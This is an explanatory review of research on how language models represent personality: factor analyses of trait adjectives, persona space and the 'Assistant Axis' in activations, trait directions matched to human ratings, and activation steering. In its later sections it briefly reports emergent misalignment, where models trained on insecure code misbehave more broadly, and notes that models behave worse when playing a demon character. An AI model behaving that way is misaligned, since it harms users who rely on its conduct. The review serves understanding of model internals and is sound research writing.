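The rows of Cutler and Condon's table are coordinates inside a model and don't correspond to people. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) used a table closer to the one psychologists use. Its 208 rows were personal stories, and its 100 columns were the trait adjectives on Goldberg's list. For each story, they asked a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, for one adjective describing its author, and recorded the log-probability that the model would answer with each word on the list. When the model split an adjective into several tokens, they added the tokens' log-probabilities.

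Raw log-probabilities mostly reflect how common a word is. "Introverted" averaged −5.7, a probability of about 0.3%, while "unenvious" averaged −20.0, or about two in a billion. Suh and colleagues therefore centred the values on zero. If each column has its own average subtracted, a positive cell means that the adjective fits this story better than it fits the average story. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits the table X into three parts:

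X = UΣVᵀ

Each row of U gives one story's position on the new dimensions, and each column of V lists the adjectives' loadings on one dimension. Σ contains the singular values, whose squares are proportional to the variance each dimension explains. With centred columns, the decomposition is equivalent to PCA. The first five dimensions explained 74.3% of the variance, and the variance explained per dimension dropped markedly after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched these five, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

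This result is weaker evidence that language models organise people along the Big Five than it first appears, because the stories had five dimensions built in. GPT-4 wrote them while playing characters with a high or low setting on each of the Big Five traits, using all 32 combinations. The result shows that Llama can often infer those settings from a story, but not that it would find five dimensions in stories by real people. If the characters had also had a setting for honesty-humility, a sixth dimension might well have appeared.

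The match was also rougher than the labels suggest. "Careless" had the highest loading on the "extraversion" dimension, and "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" had the highest loadings on the openness dimension. When Suh and colleagues used the five dimensions to guess the settings behind new stories, Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy was 79.1%. They then trained a regression to pick out the most informative adjectives for each trait, and average accuracy rose to 91.2%. For neuroticism, it rose from 77.4% to 89.3%. The regression had the advantage of labelled examples, but the probabilities of the 100 adjectives clearly contained information about neuroticism that the matching dimension had missed.

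### The good-to-bad axis

Van der Linden, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language*, looked for a single general factor among trait words. They used language models to compare words from three classic lexical studies and found a factor that ran from socially desirable to undesirable traits. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's original ratings. This figure presumably compares the words' loadings on the two factors, since the model and the ratings have only the words in common.

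The finding is not entirely new. Cutler and Condon's first component already had a congruence of 0.89 with the first component of nearly the same ratings. On that component, "intelligent" had a loading of 0.77 and "kind" had a loading of 0.78. The two words describe very different qualities, but both are compliments. We also can't tell from a general factor in text whether the general factor in human ratings reflects people's real qualities or only a tendency to describe them favourably.

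Whether researchers report a general factor or separate traits depends partly on rotation. Lexical researchers often follow PCA with varimax, a rotation that gives each component some high loadings and many near zero, and spreads the variance more evenly across components. In the human ratings, the first component's share of the variance explained by all five fell from 31.7% to 26.8% after varimax, and the third's rose from 18.3% to 21.2%. This can make a general factor much less visible. But rotation can't explain the missing traits, because neuroticism and openness remained hard to find in DeBERTa after varimax.

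Evaluation is a better explanation for those two. In all 18 models, the human components for neuroticism and openness resembled the model's first component more than any other. Words for neuroticism, such as "insecure" and "moody", are mostly criticisms, while "intelligent" and "imaginative" are compliments. A strong good-to-bad axis could account for much of what the words in each group have in common. If so, removing that axis before factoring should make the two traits easier to find. Dean Peabody found descriptive dimensions in human judgements in a similar way, by separating them from approval. Cutler and Condon did not try this. The usual rescaling of each participant's answers had at least partly corrected the human ratings for evaluation, but the paper describes no equivalent step for the model's vectors.

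The largest factor isn't always about personality. When Cutler gave a multilingual model English and Spanish adjectives together, the first factor separated the two languages, and the two familiar factors came second and third.

### Opposites that appear in similar contexts

"Talkative" and "silent" should be at opposite ends of a trait, and human ratings on such words correlate negatively. In text, however, the two words appear in similar contexts. A teacher might describe a child as either one. Older embeddings such as Word2Vec (2013) give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, so opposites can end up close together.

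Suppose one coordinate represents the topic of talking and another represents how much someone talks. "Talkative" might be (1, 0.3) and "silent" (1, −0.3). Their cosine similarity is 0.83, so they look like near-synonyms even though they have opposite values on the second coordinate.

Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025), in *Embedded Personalities*, largely avoided this problem by favouring a variety of meanings over pairs of opposites when choosing words. They took Word2Vec vectors for 100 adjectives, 20 for each Big Five trait, and grouped them with k-means, which sorts nearby vectors into a chosen number of groups. Five groups fitted best, and they largely matched the Big Five. But words chosen to represent five traits are likely to form five groups, and half of these came from asking ChatGPT for Big Five adjectives. Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb plan to repeat the test with randomly sampled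 adjectives.

*Semantic Factor Analysis* (Müller, 2026), a later study, used 50 adjectives that did include opposites, such as "talkative" and "silent". Müller measured purity, the share of words grouped with their own trait, and treated words for opposite ends of a trait as belonging together. Purity was 52.0% with plain Word2Vec vectors, while random groups of ten would reach somewhat under 40% if each were named after its most common trait. Müller then had 55 people complete a Big Five questionnaire and multiplied each word's vector by their average answer to the matching question. Purity rose to 62.5% overall and from 30% to 50% for agreeableness.

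The improvement may come from words with similar average answers getting vectors of more similar length. It can't come from human data correcting the model's representation of personality, because factor analysis relies on which answers go together in the same people, and averages don't contain that information. Multiplying a vector by one number also changes its length but not its direction.

In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) grouped 2,818 adjectives with k-means, using a newer embedding model that its developer had tuned on personality text. The tightest of their six groups included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which describe different shortcomings but all have a negative prefix and an unfavourable meaning. K-means also cannot represent "kind"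 and "unkind" as two ends of one trait, because it puts each word in a single group and the groups have no direction.

The fill-in-the-blank method should reduce the problem, since the word before "and kind" will usually be favourable too, but it doesn't remove it. Cutler noticed that "obedient" and "disobedient" weren't opposites in RoBERTa. Each loaded strongly on a different factor and was neutral on the other. The story method handles opposites best. A story about a noisy party makes "talkative" more likely and "quiet" less likely, so the two columns move in opposite directions. Suh and colleagues found strong negative correlations between words from opposite ends of a trait.

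### Single words and whole sentences

Bouguettaya and Stuart tested their groups on up to a million Reddit comments. One negative group accounted for over 83% of the trait adjectives in most of the communities, so it barely distinguished one community from another. Groups based on the Big Five distinguished them better. For instance, words related to neuroticism were most common in a forum about marriage, at 19.11% of the trait adjectives there. Bouguettaya and Stuart concluded that machine learning may not be able to replace established psychological theories.

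The result is stronger evidence against that way of grouping words than for the Big Five. Bouguettaya and Stuart also compared how closely each set of groups matched 300 questionnaire items. The Big Five scored 0.3121 and the groups from the adjective list scored 0.3082, a tiny advantage for the Big Five, especially since the items were written to measure it. They acknowledge that their embedding model may also have favoured the Big Five, but report that other models and clustering methods made little difference.

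Their most informative result came from grouping the 300 items themselves, which are short sentences, into five clusters. Four of the Big Five appeared, including neuroticism and openness, the two traits that Cutler and Condon couldn't recover from single words. Extraversion, which Cutler and Condon had recovered well, was missing. So which traits are missing depends on the input and the method, and no trait is missing from language models in general.

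Sentences may help with neuroticism because they describe what someone does or feels. "Moody" is mostly a criticism, while "Get upset by unpleasant thoughts" describes a particular reaction. Abdurahman et al. (2023) used embeddings of questionnaire items to predict people's ratings of previously unrated items, about as accurately as human judges with an incentive to be accurate. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) instead had a model answer questionnaires as 310 simulated people and recovered a coherent structure from the answers. That structure reflects how the model plays the characters as well as what the words mean.

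### Choosing the number of dimensions

Some of the studies also decided how many dimensions to look for before they saw the results.

| Study | Trait words | How they chose the number | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler | Several lists, up to 1,005 | Inspected the factors afterwards | Two factors, with a third in the longest list |
| Cutler and Condon | 435 in the main test | Extracted five to compare with the Big Five | Three recognisable components |
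| Suh and colleagues | 100 | Kept five, with a drop after the fifth | Five, from stories with five built-in traits |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Three classic lists | Tested for a general factor | One factor for social desirability |
| Bouguettaya and Stuart | 2,818 | Compared two to ten groups | Six groups that described communities poorly |
| Müller | 50 | Used five for the main result | Five groups, with 62.5% purity |

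K-means always returns the number of groups the user specifies, so finding five groups is not by itself evidence for five traits. The silhouette score, a common check, measures how much closer each word is to its own group than to the nearest other group. In Müller's weighted data, the score was highest for four groups, one of which contained 20 words that mixed extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The grouping was also based on five principal components that explained only 30.1% of the variance in the word vectors, so it left out most of the variation.

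The software package *Semantic Factor Analysis of Language Model Embeddings* lets researchers choose among several ways to convert embeddings into similarities and several rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

The evidence for two or three broad dimensions is still better than the evidence for five, because those two or three kept appearing when the word list, sentence or model changed. Averaged across Cutler and Condon's eight sentences, the first five components explained 20.0%, 12.6%, 9.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% of the variance, with a drop after the third. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards. Larger and newer models gave clearer structure in that study, so current ones might separate neuroticism and openness better.

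Similarities between words are also weak evidence of what a model represents when it reads about a particular person. "Honest" and "conscientious" could be close neighbours in all of these analyses, and a model might still distinguish Ruth, a land surveyor who returned a fee, from an equally conscientious colleague who kept it.

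## What dimensions appear in a model's activations when it plays a character?

A model's activations change when it answers questions as different characters, such as a pirate, a consultant or a hive. Researchers can average the activations for each character and look for the directions along which the averages differ most. This method is closer to the case of Ruth, the land surveyor, than comparing trait words is, because a character combines many traits.

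Several groups looked for these dimensions in 2026, and they generally found that a few directions account for much of the variation. They didn't all find the same few directions, which is a reason for caution about the strong form of the concentration claim, that a model's many characters are surface variation on a handful of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss that reading in *Where is the Mind?*, while asking what in a language model might count as a mind.

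### Building persona space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, ranging from "gamer" and "evaluator" to "oracle" and "hive". Each role had five prompts telling the model to play it. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

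Another model judged how far each response stayed in character. Lu and colleagues separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the model playing the role acted the part while still calling itself an AI. A role such as "robot" could yield a vector for each kind that had at least ten responses. Each vector is the average activation at a middle layer over all tokens in those responses.

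This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall average, ran PCA, and called the result persona space. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The count varies almost fivefold even though the roles and questions were the same for each model. The models differ in both size and developer, so we can't tell which of these matters.

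Lu and colleagues compared components across models by measuring how closely each role's vector pointed along a component, then correlating these similarities between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters are at one end of this component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other.

Only the first component is clearly common to all three models. The second runs from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" and "procrastinator" in both Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two. Gemma's second component separates chefs and bartenders from theorists and synthesizers, and its correlation with each of the others is below 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and both are nearly unrelated to Gemma's. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for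 the third component, such as "empathetic ↔ blunt?" for Qwen.

### The Assistant Axis

The evaluators and consultants at one end of the first component resemble the helpful character a chatbot plays by default. Lu and colleagues checked this by having each model answer the 240 questions as itself and locating its average activation on the top ten components, each scaled so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. On the first component, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine, it was nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end.

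They then defined a direction for this difference without using PCA:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the full role-play vectors)

At the middle layer, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. The two are close, but the angle between them could be as large as 45 degrees, so they are not interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, because a new model's first component may be something else.

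The Assistant Axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant. This distance isn't a trait in any personality framework. Characters as different as "angel" and "demon" are at similar distances, although the model behaves worse as the demon. A user who knew only a character's position on this axis would have little idea whether to trust that character.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis came from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They passed responses from the chatbot version of Gemma 2 27B through its base model, the version before that training, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chatbot's corresponding components, and the default Assistant's responses again lay at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axes probably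 come from the original training text.

This is good evidence that chatbot training didn't create the distinctions, but the base model only processed responses the chatbot had written. If the chatbot writes differently as a bard than as a consultant, the activations of both models could reflect that difference in the text. We don't know whether the base model would produce the same range of characters if it wrote the responses itself.

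The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a separate Assistant Axis for each of 30 non-English languages in Qwen3-32B. Their cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. The Assistant Axis reappears across models more reliably than any other direction, but it depends partly on the text used to find it.

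### Trait scales instead of roles

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Yilin Geng and colleagues started from traits. They compared Qwen 2.5-7B with the results of an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. They removed scales about things like hair colour and occupation, and those for which the model gave too few clear responses, leaving 385 for the final comparison.

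Human ratings of 2,000 characters were used to correlate every scale with every other. If people rate the kind characters as forgiving too, the correlation between those two scales is high.

They also built a direction in the model's activations for each scale. They took the five characters whom people had rated closest to each end and told the model to be each one, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. The model described what it would do in ten scenarios, three times each, which gave 150 responses per end. A second model discarded responses that didn't clearly express the intended end. They then subtracted the average activation for one end from the average for the other, which gave a pole-difference vector of 3,584 numbers for each scale. Finally, they correlated these vectors with one another to produce a second matrix with the same rows and columns as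 the human one.

Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the model's correlations and the human correlations themselves correlated at 0.765. Part of this could come from recognizing synonyms, so Geng and colleagues grouped scales that people used almost interchangeably and dropped all pairs within a group. The correlation was still 0.708.

Squaring 0.765 gives 0.59, so the model's correlations leave about two-fifths of the variation in the human correlations unexplained. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because the matrices from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.998. Some of the mismatch is harmless, since the worst-matched scales include Coke–Pepsi and plastic–wooden, which may not belong in a study of personality.

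The 0.765 figure may also be somewhat too high. Human ratings determined which characters the model played, so traits that people see in the same characters can get similar directions for that reason alone. Geng and colleagues also used prompts that name only the trait. On 220 scales for which every method worked, the match with human ratings was 0.635 with trait names alone, compared with 0.775 with characters and traits together. The lower figure could be an underestimate, however, because the model often wouldn't act out a harmful trait without a character to play. With trait names alone, a third of the morally loaded scales had too few responses at the harmful end.

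The first principal component of the 385 pole-difference vectors explains 37% of the variance, the second explains 22%, and the third explains less than 10%. The scales with the highest loadings on the first component include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague. Those on the second include warm–cold, cruel–kind and grumpy–cheery. The two components resemble competence and warmth, the two axes that social psychologists found in people's impressions of one another.

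But the scale for small versus big vocabulary also has one of the highest loadings on the competence component. A character with a big vocabulary uses different words, and the activations at those words will differ for that reason alone. The competence component may therefore partly reflect writing style.

### Why the leading axes differ

Lu and colleagues found an Assistant-like axis, while Geng and colleagues found dimensions of competence and warmth. The two studies used different models, but the differences in their designs could be enough to produce this disagreement.

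In persona space, each point is a role, so the first component is the direction along which the listed roles differ most. In the study of trait scales, each point is the difference between two groups of characters, so anything the groups share cancels out. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the last is 5 when the model plays a character and 0 when it answers as itself. Kind characters average (2, 1, 5) and cruel ones average (−2, 1, 5). Subtracting gives (4, 0, 0). The last coordinate cancels because both groups are characters, so an analysis of these differences can't detect the effect of playing a character, even though that effect is large.

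Roles differ on a coordinate like this one. A model can play a consultant with little change from its usual manner, but it can't play a leviathan that way. Lu and colleagues' PCA left out the default Assistant's average but included partial role-play vectors, which come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. There were 275 roles and up to 463 vectors, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed both a full and a partial vector. The data therefore already contained a contrast between being an AI and being someone else, which probably helped make that contrast the first principal component.

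Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in the same three models. For each trait, they subtracted the activations for responses to prompts that discouraged it from those for responses to prompts that encouraged it. The first component ran roughly from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, though in Llama it was closer to agreeable versus antagonistic. Seven components explained 70% of the variance in Llama, compared with 19 for roles. Both analyses used the same model, so neither count can be the number of dimensions in Llama's representation of character.

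Lu and colleagues interpret the first trait axis as another sign of the Assistant, since developers want a chatbot to be conscientious and not bitter. The axis could also reflect a general distinction between good and bad qualities, like the one that dominates models' comparisons of trait words. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies train the Assistant to have qualities people approve of.

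*Persona Cartography* (2026) takes a different approach and changes the model's weights. It trains adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to strengthen or weaken each of the Big Five traits. These traits were chosen in advance as the coordinates for describing a model's persona, so the design isn't meant to discover how many dimensions there are.

### The list of roles sets the shares

The choice of roles can affect variance shares more than any property of the model. Suppose a model represents two traits, A and B, on perpendicular axes and otherwise treats them alike. A researcher has it play 100 roles. Ninety vary only on A, half at +1 and half at −1, and the other ten vary only on B, with the same spread. The variance is 90/100 = 0.9 on axis A and 10/100 = 0.1 on axis B. In PCA, the first component explains 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.2.

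With 50 roles of each kind, axis A explains 50% of the variance and the participation ratio is 2, although the model is the same. In the first sample, the model separates the ten roles on axis B as well as it separates the ninety on axis A.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe something close to a real version of this example in *The Granularity Axis*. They reused Lu and colleagues' 240 questions and much the same procedure, but their 75 roles covered five social scales, from individuals to nations and global bodies. The roles included a worried parent, a community organizer, a hospital administrator, a central bank governor and the president of the World Bank.

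The first component now ran from individuals to institutions. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues used, it explained 46% of the variance. The difference between the average large-scale role and the average small-scale role had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with this component. In the two smaller models that Qin and colleagues tested, the same kind of direction had similarities of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis, so their first component is not the Assistant Axis.

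So the same model can have a different main dimension of character depending on whether the list of roles contains bards and ghosts or parents and central bankers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and that their data may miss some dimensions, but they say they have at least captured important ones, since relatively few components explain most of the variation. That is reasonable, but a narrow list of roles could also produce few components.

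Similarly, competence's share depends on how many of the 385 trait scales concern knowledge, diligence or precision, and on how strongly those traits change the responses. If the quiz had included ten times as many questions about honesty, honesty might have had its own component.

### What averaging removes

Each role's vector is an average over hundreds of responses, so PCA on these vectors leaves out the variation among a role's responses. This makes the role look more dominant than it is in any single answer.

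Suppose that, along some direction, the averages of different roles have a variance of 1, and responses within each role have a variance of 4 around their average. The role then accounts for 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the variance among single responses. If responses vary independently, averaging 1,200 of them per role reduces their contribution to the variance from 4 to about 0.003, so the role accounts for 99.7% of the variance among the averages. With only ten responses per role, the minimum in Lu and colleagues' study, that contribution would be 0.4, and the role would account for 71%.

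Averaging removes clutter, such as the choice of one phrase over another, but it also removes the way a character's behaviour depends on the situation. One character might be strict about measurements and lax about appointments, and another might be the opposite. Averaged over enough questions, they could look equally conscientious.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) suggests that this variation can be large. It examined neurons linked to personality in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B and plotted how their activation patterns changed with the topic. Within some personality domains, the largest distances between situations, though not necessarily the typical ones, were of the same order as the distances between quite different personalities. A single average per personality would leave out all of this variation.

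Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, also argue that one averaged direction misses a persona's finer traits. They train a classifier to detect whether a prompt contains a persona, remove the direction it relies on, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier does better than chance, and treat all the removed directions together as the persona's subspace.

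A persona may take several rounds to remove even if it doesn't have several distinct parts, because each classifier learns from only a few hundred examples and may find its direction only approximately, leaving some of the same signal behind. The personas are also mostly narrow, such as using emoji or answering in Chinese. Still, the procedure can find small differences that averaging and PCA would miss, and someone could apply it to honesty or orderliness.

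Because the averages cover every token of a response, they also reflect vocabulary and tone, not just character. Qin and colleagues tested whether wording explained the individual-to-institution axis by having the models process the same text after different role prompts. The order of the roles along the axis barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama 3.1 8B, so wording alone can't explain the axis.

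A related test used matched roles that also varied in emotional tone and formality. After accounting for tone, formality and subject, the role's social scale explained 94% of the remaining variance in Qwen and 74% in Llama at the end of the role prompt. When the models were processing identical text, those figures fell to 4% and 15%. The axis still ordered roles by scale almost perfectly in subject areas not used to build it, with average rank correlations of 0.93 and 1.00, so a distinction can be recoverable even when it explains very little of the variance.

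Adding detail to characters may also bring their average activations closer together. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes personas that start from simple demographic facts and gradually gain behavioural and psychological details. The distances between the personas' final-layer activations, averaged over each persona's responses, shrank as the descriptions grew richer. The paper calls this "persona manifold collapse".

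This result is worrying for anyone who hopes a longer description will make a model's representation of a person more individual. But it doesn't establish that the personas became harder to tell apart, because the responses around each average may also have become less scattered. Training a classifier to separate the detailed personas would test this more directly.

### Counting past the first few components

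Geng and colleagues' first two components explain 59% of the variance, and the remaining 41% also has structure. Explaining 90% took 21 components, and the participation ratio was 5.16. When the researchers removed the first component from every trait direction, the match with human ratings fell only from 0.765 to 0.614, so much of what the model has in common with people lies outside its largest component.

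*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) used a much longer list of about 2,000 personas. Around 1,500 came from a collection of synthetic personas covering professions, demographics and values. The other 500 were literary characters, chosen partly for their rare combinations of traits. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played the personas and answered 40 questions adapted from personality questionnaires.

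The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points spread out. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because an ant on the sheet can move in only two independent directions. For the personas, the estimates ranged from 15 to 23, while PCA needed between 200 and 500 components to cover 99% of the variance. These figures can both be right because PCA uses only straight axes, so it needs extra ones to cover a curved surface.

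| Study | What the points are | How many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 377 to 463 role vectors | 4, 8 and 19 components for 70% of variance |
| Lu and colleagues | About 240 trait differences | 4, 4 and 7 components for 70% |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait scales | Participation ratio of 5.2; 21 components for 90% |
| Qin and colleagues | 75 roles on five social scales | Participation ratios from 3.4 to 8.6 |
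| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | Intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23; 200 to 500 components for 99% |

The rows use different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a count of dimensions means little unless the threshold and sample are also reported. Depending on those two choices, it is defensible to say that models represent characters with four dimensions or with five hundred.

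Xu and colleagues also tested whether the smaller directions matter for behaviour. They had the personas answer 150 questions about particular situations, then picked sets of three: a reference persona, one that behaved much like it, and one that behaved very differently. They checked whether the similar persona was closer to the reference in activation space than the different one. In Llama, measured by ordinary distance, it was closer 62.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

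Adjusting the distance so that a step along a low-variance direction counted for more raised accuracy to 64.3%. A measure that also followed the curved shape of the data reached 68.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern. If low-variance directions contained only noise, giving them more weight should have made the predictions worse.

The gains are modest, and the smallest directions seem to add little. Accuracy was 67.1% with enough components to cover 95% of the variance, and 68.2% with enough for 99%. Even the best measure was wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen personas that behaved very alike or very differently. So a persona's average position is a rough guide to what it will do, however many dimensions we count.

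Larger models may spread the differences between characters over more dimensions. With the same 75 roles, the first component's share fell from 53% in Qwen3-8B to 46% in Qwen3-32B, and from 42% in Llama 3.1 8B to 31% in the 70B version. The participation ratio in Llama rose from 5.0 to 8.6. Two model families are not enough to establish a trend, and none of these studies used the strongest current models. Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect larger models to use fewer dimensions for characters.

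Further training can reduce the number of dimensions along which a model's personas differ. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave more widely after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The researchers gave Qwen3 models many persona prompts and used the activations at the last token of each prompt to calculate the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variation between personas. The variant trained on insecure code used fewer directions, especially in the layers near the output. This measurement doesn't average over responses, so averaging can't explain the drop.

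### Playing a character and reading about a person

Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space account for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat, depending on the model. They measured this on 18,777 chatbot responses from a public collection of conversations. They suggest that most of the remaining variance concerns the content and grammar of the response.

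A model's position on the Assistant Axis depends heavily on the topic of conversation, as well as on the character it is playing. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a response's position from the user's latest message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner life moved it away.

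When a user describes Ruth, the model normally answers as the Assistant rather than as Ruth, and the facts about her are part of the content. Those facts may lie mostly outside persona space, in the 66% to 81% of variance that its components don't cover. A low-dimensional persona space would limit the range of characters a model can adopt, but not necessarily how many facts it can represent about someone else.

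Geng and colleagues tested whether their trait directions also work when the model reads dialogue. They gave it lines spoken by 256 fictional characters, none of whom it had played when they built the directions, and compared its activations with all 385 directions. For a typical character, the resulting profile correlated at 0.33 with human ratings. On the 195 scales where the model and people agreed best, the correlation was 0.40 for a typical character and 0.77 for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*.

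The model did worst on characters whose speech gives a misleading impression. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined to the model, which had only his lines. Raters who knew what he does in the story saw him as a spontaneous goof-off. A description of Ruth would mention that she returned a fee, giving the model evidence about her conduct that these quotations mostly lacked.

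## Can one trait be steered without moving the others?

Steering directly tests whether one trait in a model's behaviour can be changed without changing the others. Persona averages and trait directions only show where traits lie in the model's activations. If a researcher steers a model towards extraversion and its answers also become kinder and calmer, extraversion isn't a separate trait in that model.

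A full test steers each trait in turn and measures all five every time, which few studies do. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steered one trait at a time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and strengthened or weakened the features that best separated high from low levels of the trait. Human judges recognised steering towards conscientiousness in 98% of trials but steering towards openness in only 30%. Courtis and Hu didn't measure whether steering one trait changed the others, though they expected it to change some of them.

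### Overlapping directions

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built their directions from Big5-Chat, a collection of texts with personality labels. For each trait, they took 5,000 texts high in the trait and 5,000 low in it, recorded the model's activation at the last token of each text, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then combined the results across layers.

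The resulting directions overlapped considerably. The cosine similarity was 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, but only 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion. If we reverse neuroticism to get emotional stability, all ten cosines are positive and average 0.39. A shared good-to-bad axis, like the one that dominates models' comparisons of trait words, would produce this pattern.

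Bhandari, Fay and colleagues also ran PCA on the five directions. The top three components explained between 93% and 96% of the variance in each of four models, which they take as evidence that personality traits share a low-dimensional space. The result is less striking than it looks because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which leaves five points spanning at most four dimensions. Even five perpendicular directions of equal length would then have 75% of their variance on the top three components.

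### How the method affects the overlap

Subtracting averages mixes in any trait that goes along with the intended one, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a character's activation is

a = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the character's scores on two traits, each with a variance of 1, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. By construction, this model keeps the traits apart. But suppose the scores correlate at 0.5 among the characters in the sample. If the high group on the first trait averages +1 and the low group −1, then the high group will average about +0.5 on the second trait and the low group −0.5. Subtracting gives

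v₁ = 2u₁ + u₂

and the same steps for the second trait give

v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂

The cosine similarity of v₁ and v₂ is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. Regression instead finds the weights that best predict s₁ from a, which are u₁ because u₁·a = s₁. For the second trait it finds u₂, and the cosine similarity of u₁ and u₂ is 0. The same model and characters can therefore give a cosine similarity of 0.8 or 0, depending on the method.

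The difference-of-means cosine in this example is 2r/(1 + r²) for any correlation r. A correlation of 0.2 gives a cosine of 0.38, about the average among Bhandari, Fay and colleagues' directions, so weak links between traits in the training texts could account for much of the overlap they found. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that existing studies usually derive their directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the final tokens of responses, and any of these could also bring in other traits along with the intended one.

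Frising and Balcells used regression and found little overlap between their five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The example can't explain their result as regression separating traits that subtraction would have mixed, because they first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. In the example, the average activation at score s is su₁ + 0.5su₂, so all the averages lie on one line. A regression fitted only to those averages can't separate the traits, and the solution with the smallest weights would again give a cosine of 0.8.

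The directions' low overlap must have another cause. The traits may have been only weakly correlated among the 406 characters, or the fit may have reduced the overlap. Ten questions with five possible answers allow at most 41 different totals per trait, so each regression had at most 41 averages to fit in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many directions fit that little data perfectly, so the chosen one will partly reflect chance features of the sample, and random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The directions weren't only noise, however, because they cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, and Frising and Balcells hadn't used those adjectives in the fit.

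### Removing the overlap

Some of the same researchers then tested whether removing the overlap removes the side effects. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with the original directions and with five altered versions. The cleanest alteration makes all five directions perpendicular at once, changing them as little as possible. In the two-trait example, this turns v₁ and v₂ back into u₁ and u₂, and the side effects disappear.

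Making the directions perpendicular hardly helped in Llama. The table shows how much each trait's rating differed between steering up and steering down with these directions. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference is 4.

| Steered trait | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
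| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

Steering moved the intended trait by 3.1 points on average and the other traits by 2.2. Steering openness changed extraversion slightly more than it changed openness. Making this model as conscientious as Ruth, the land surveyor, would also make it much more agreeable, although Ruth is below average on agreeableness.

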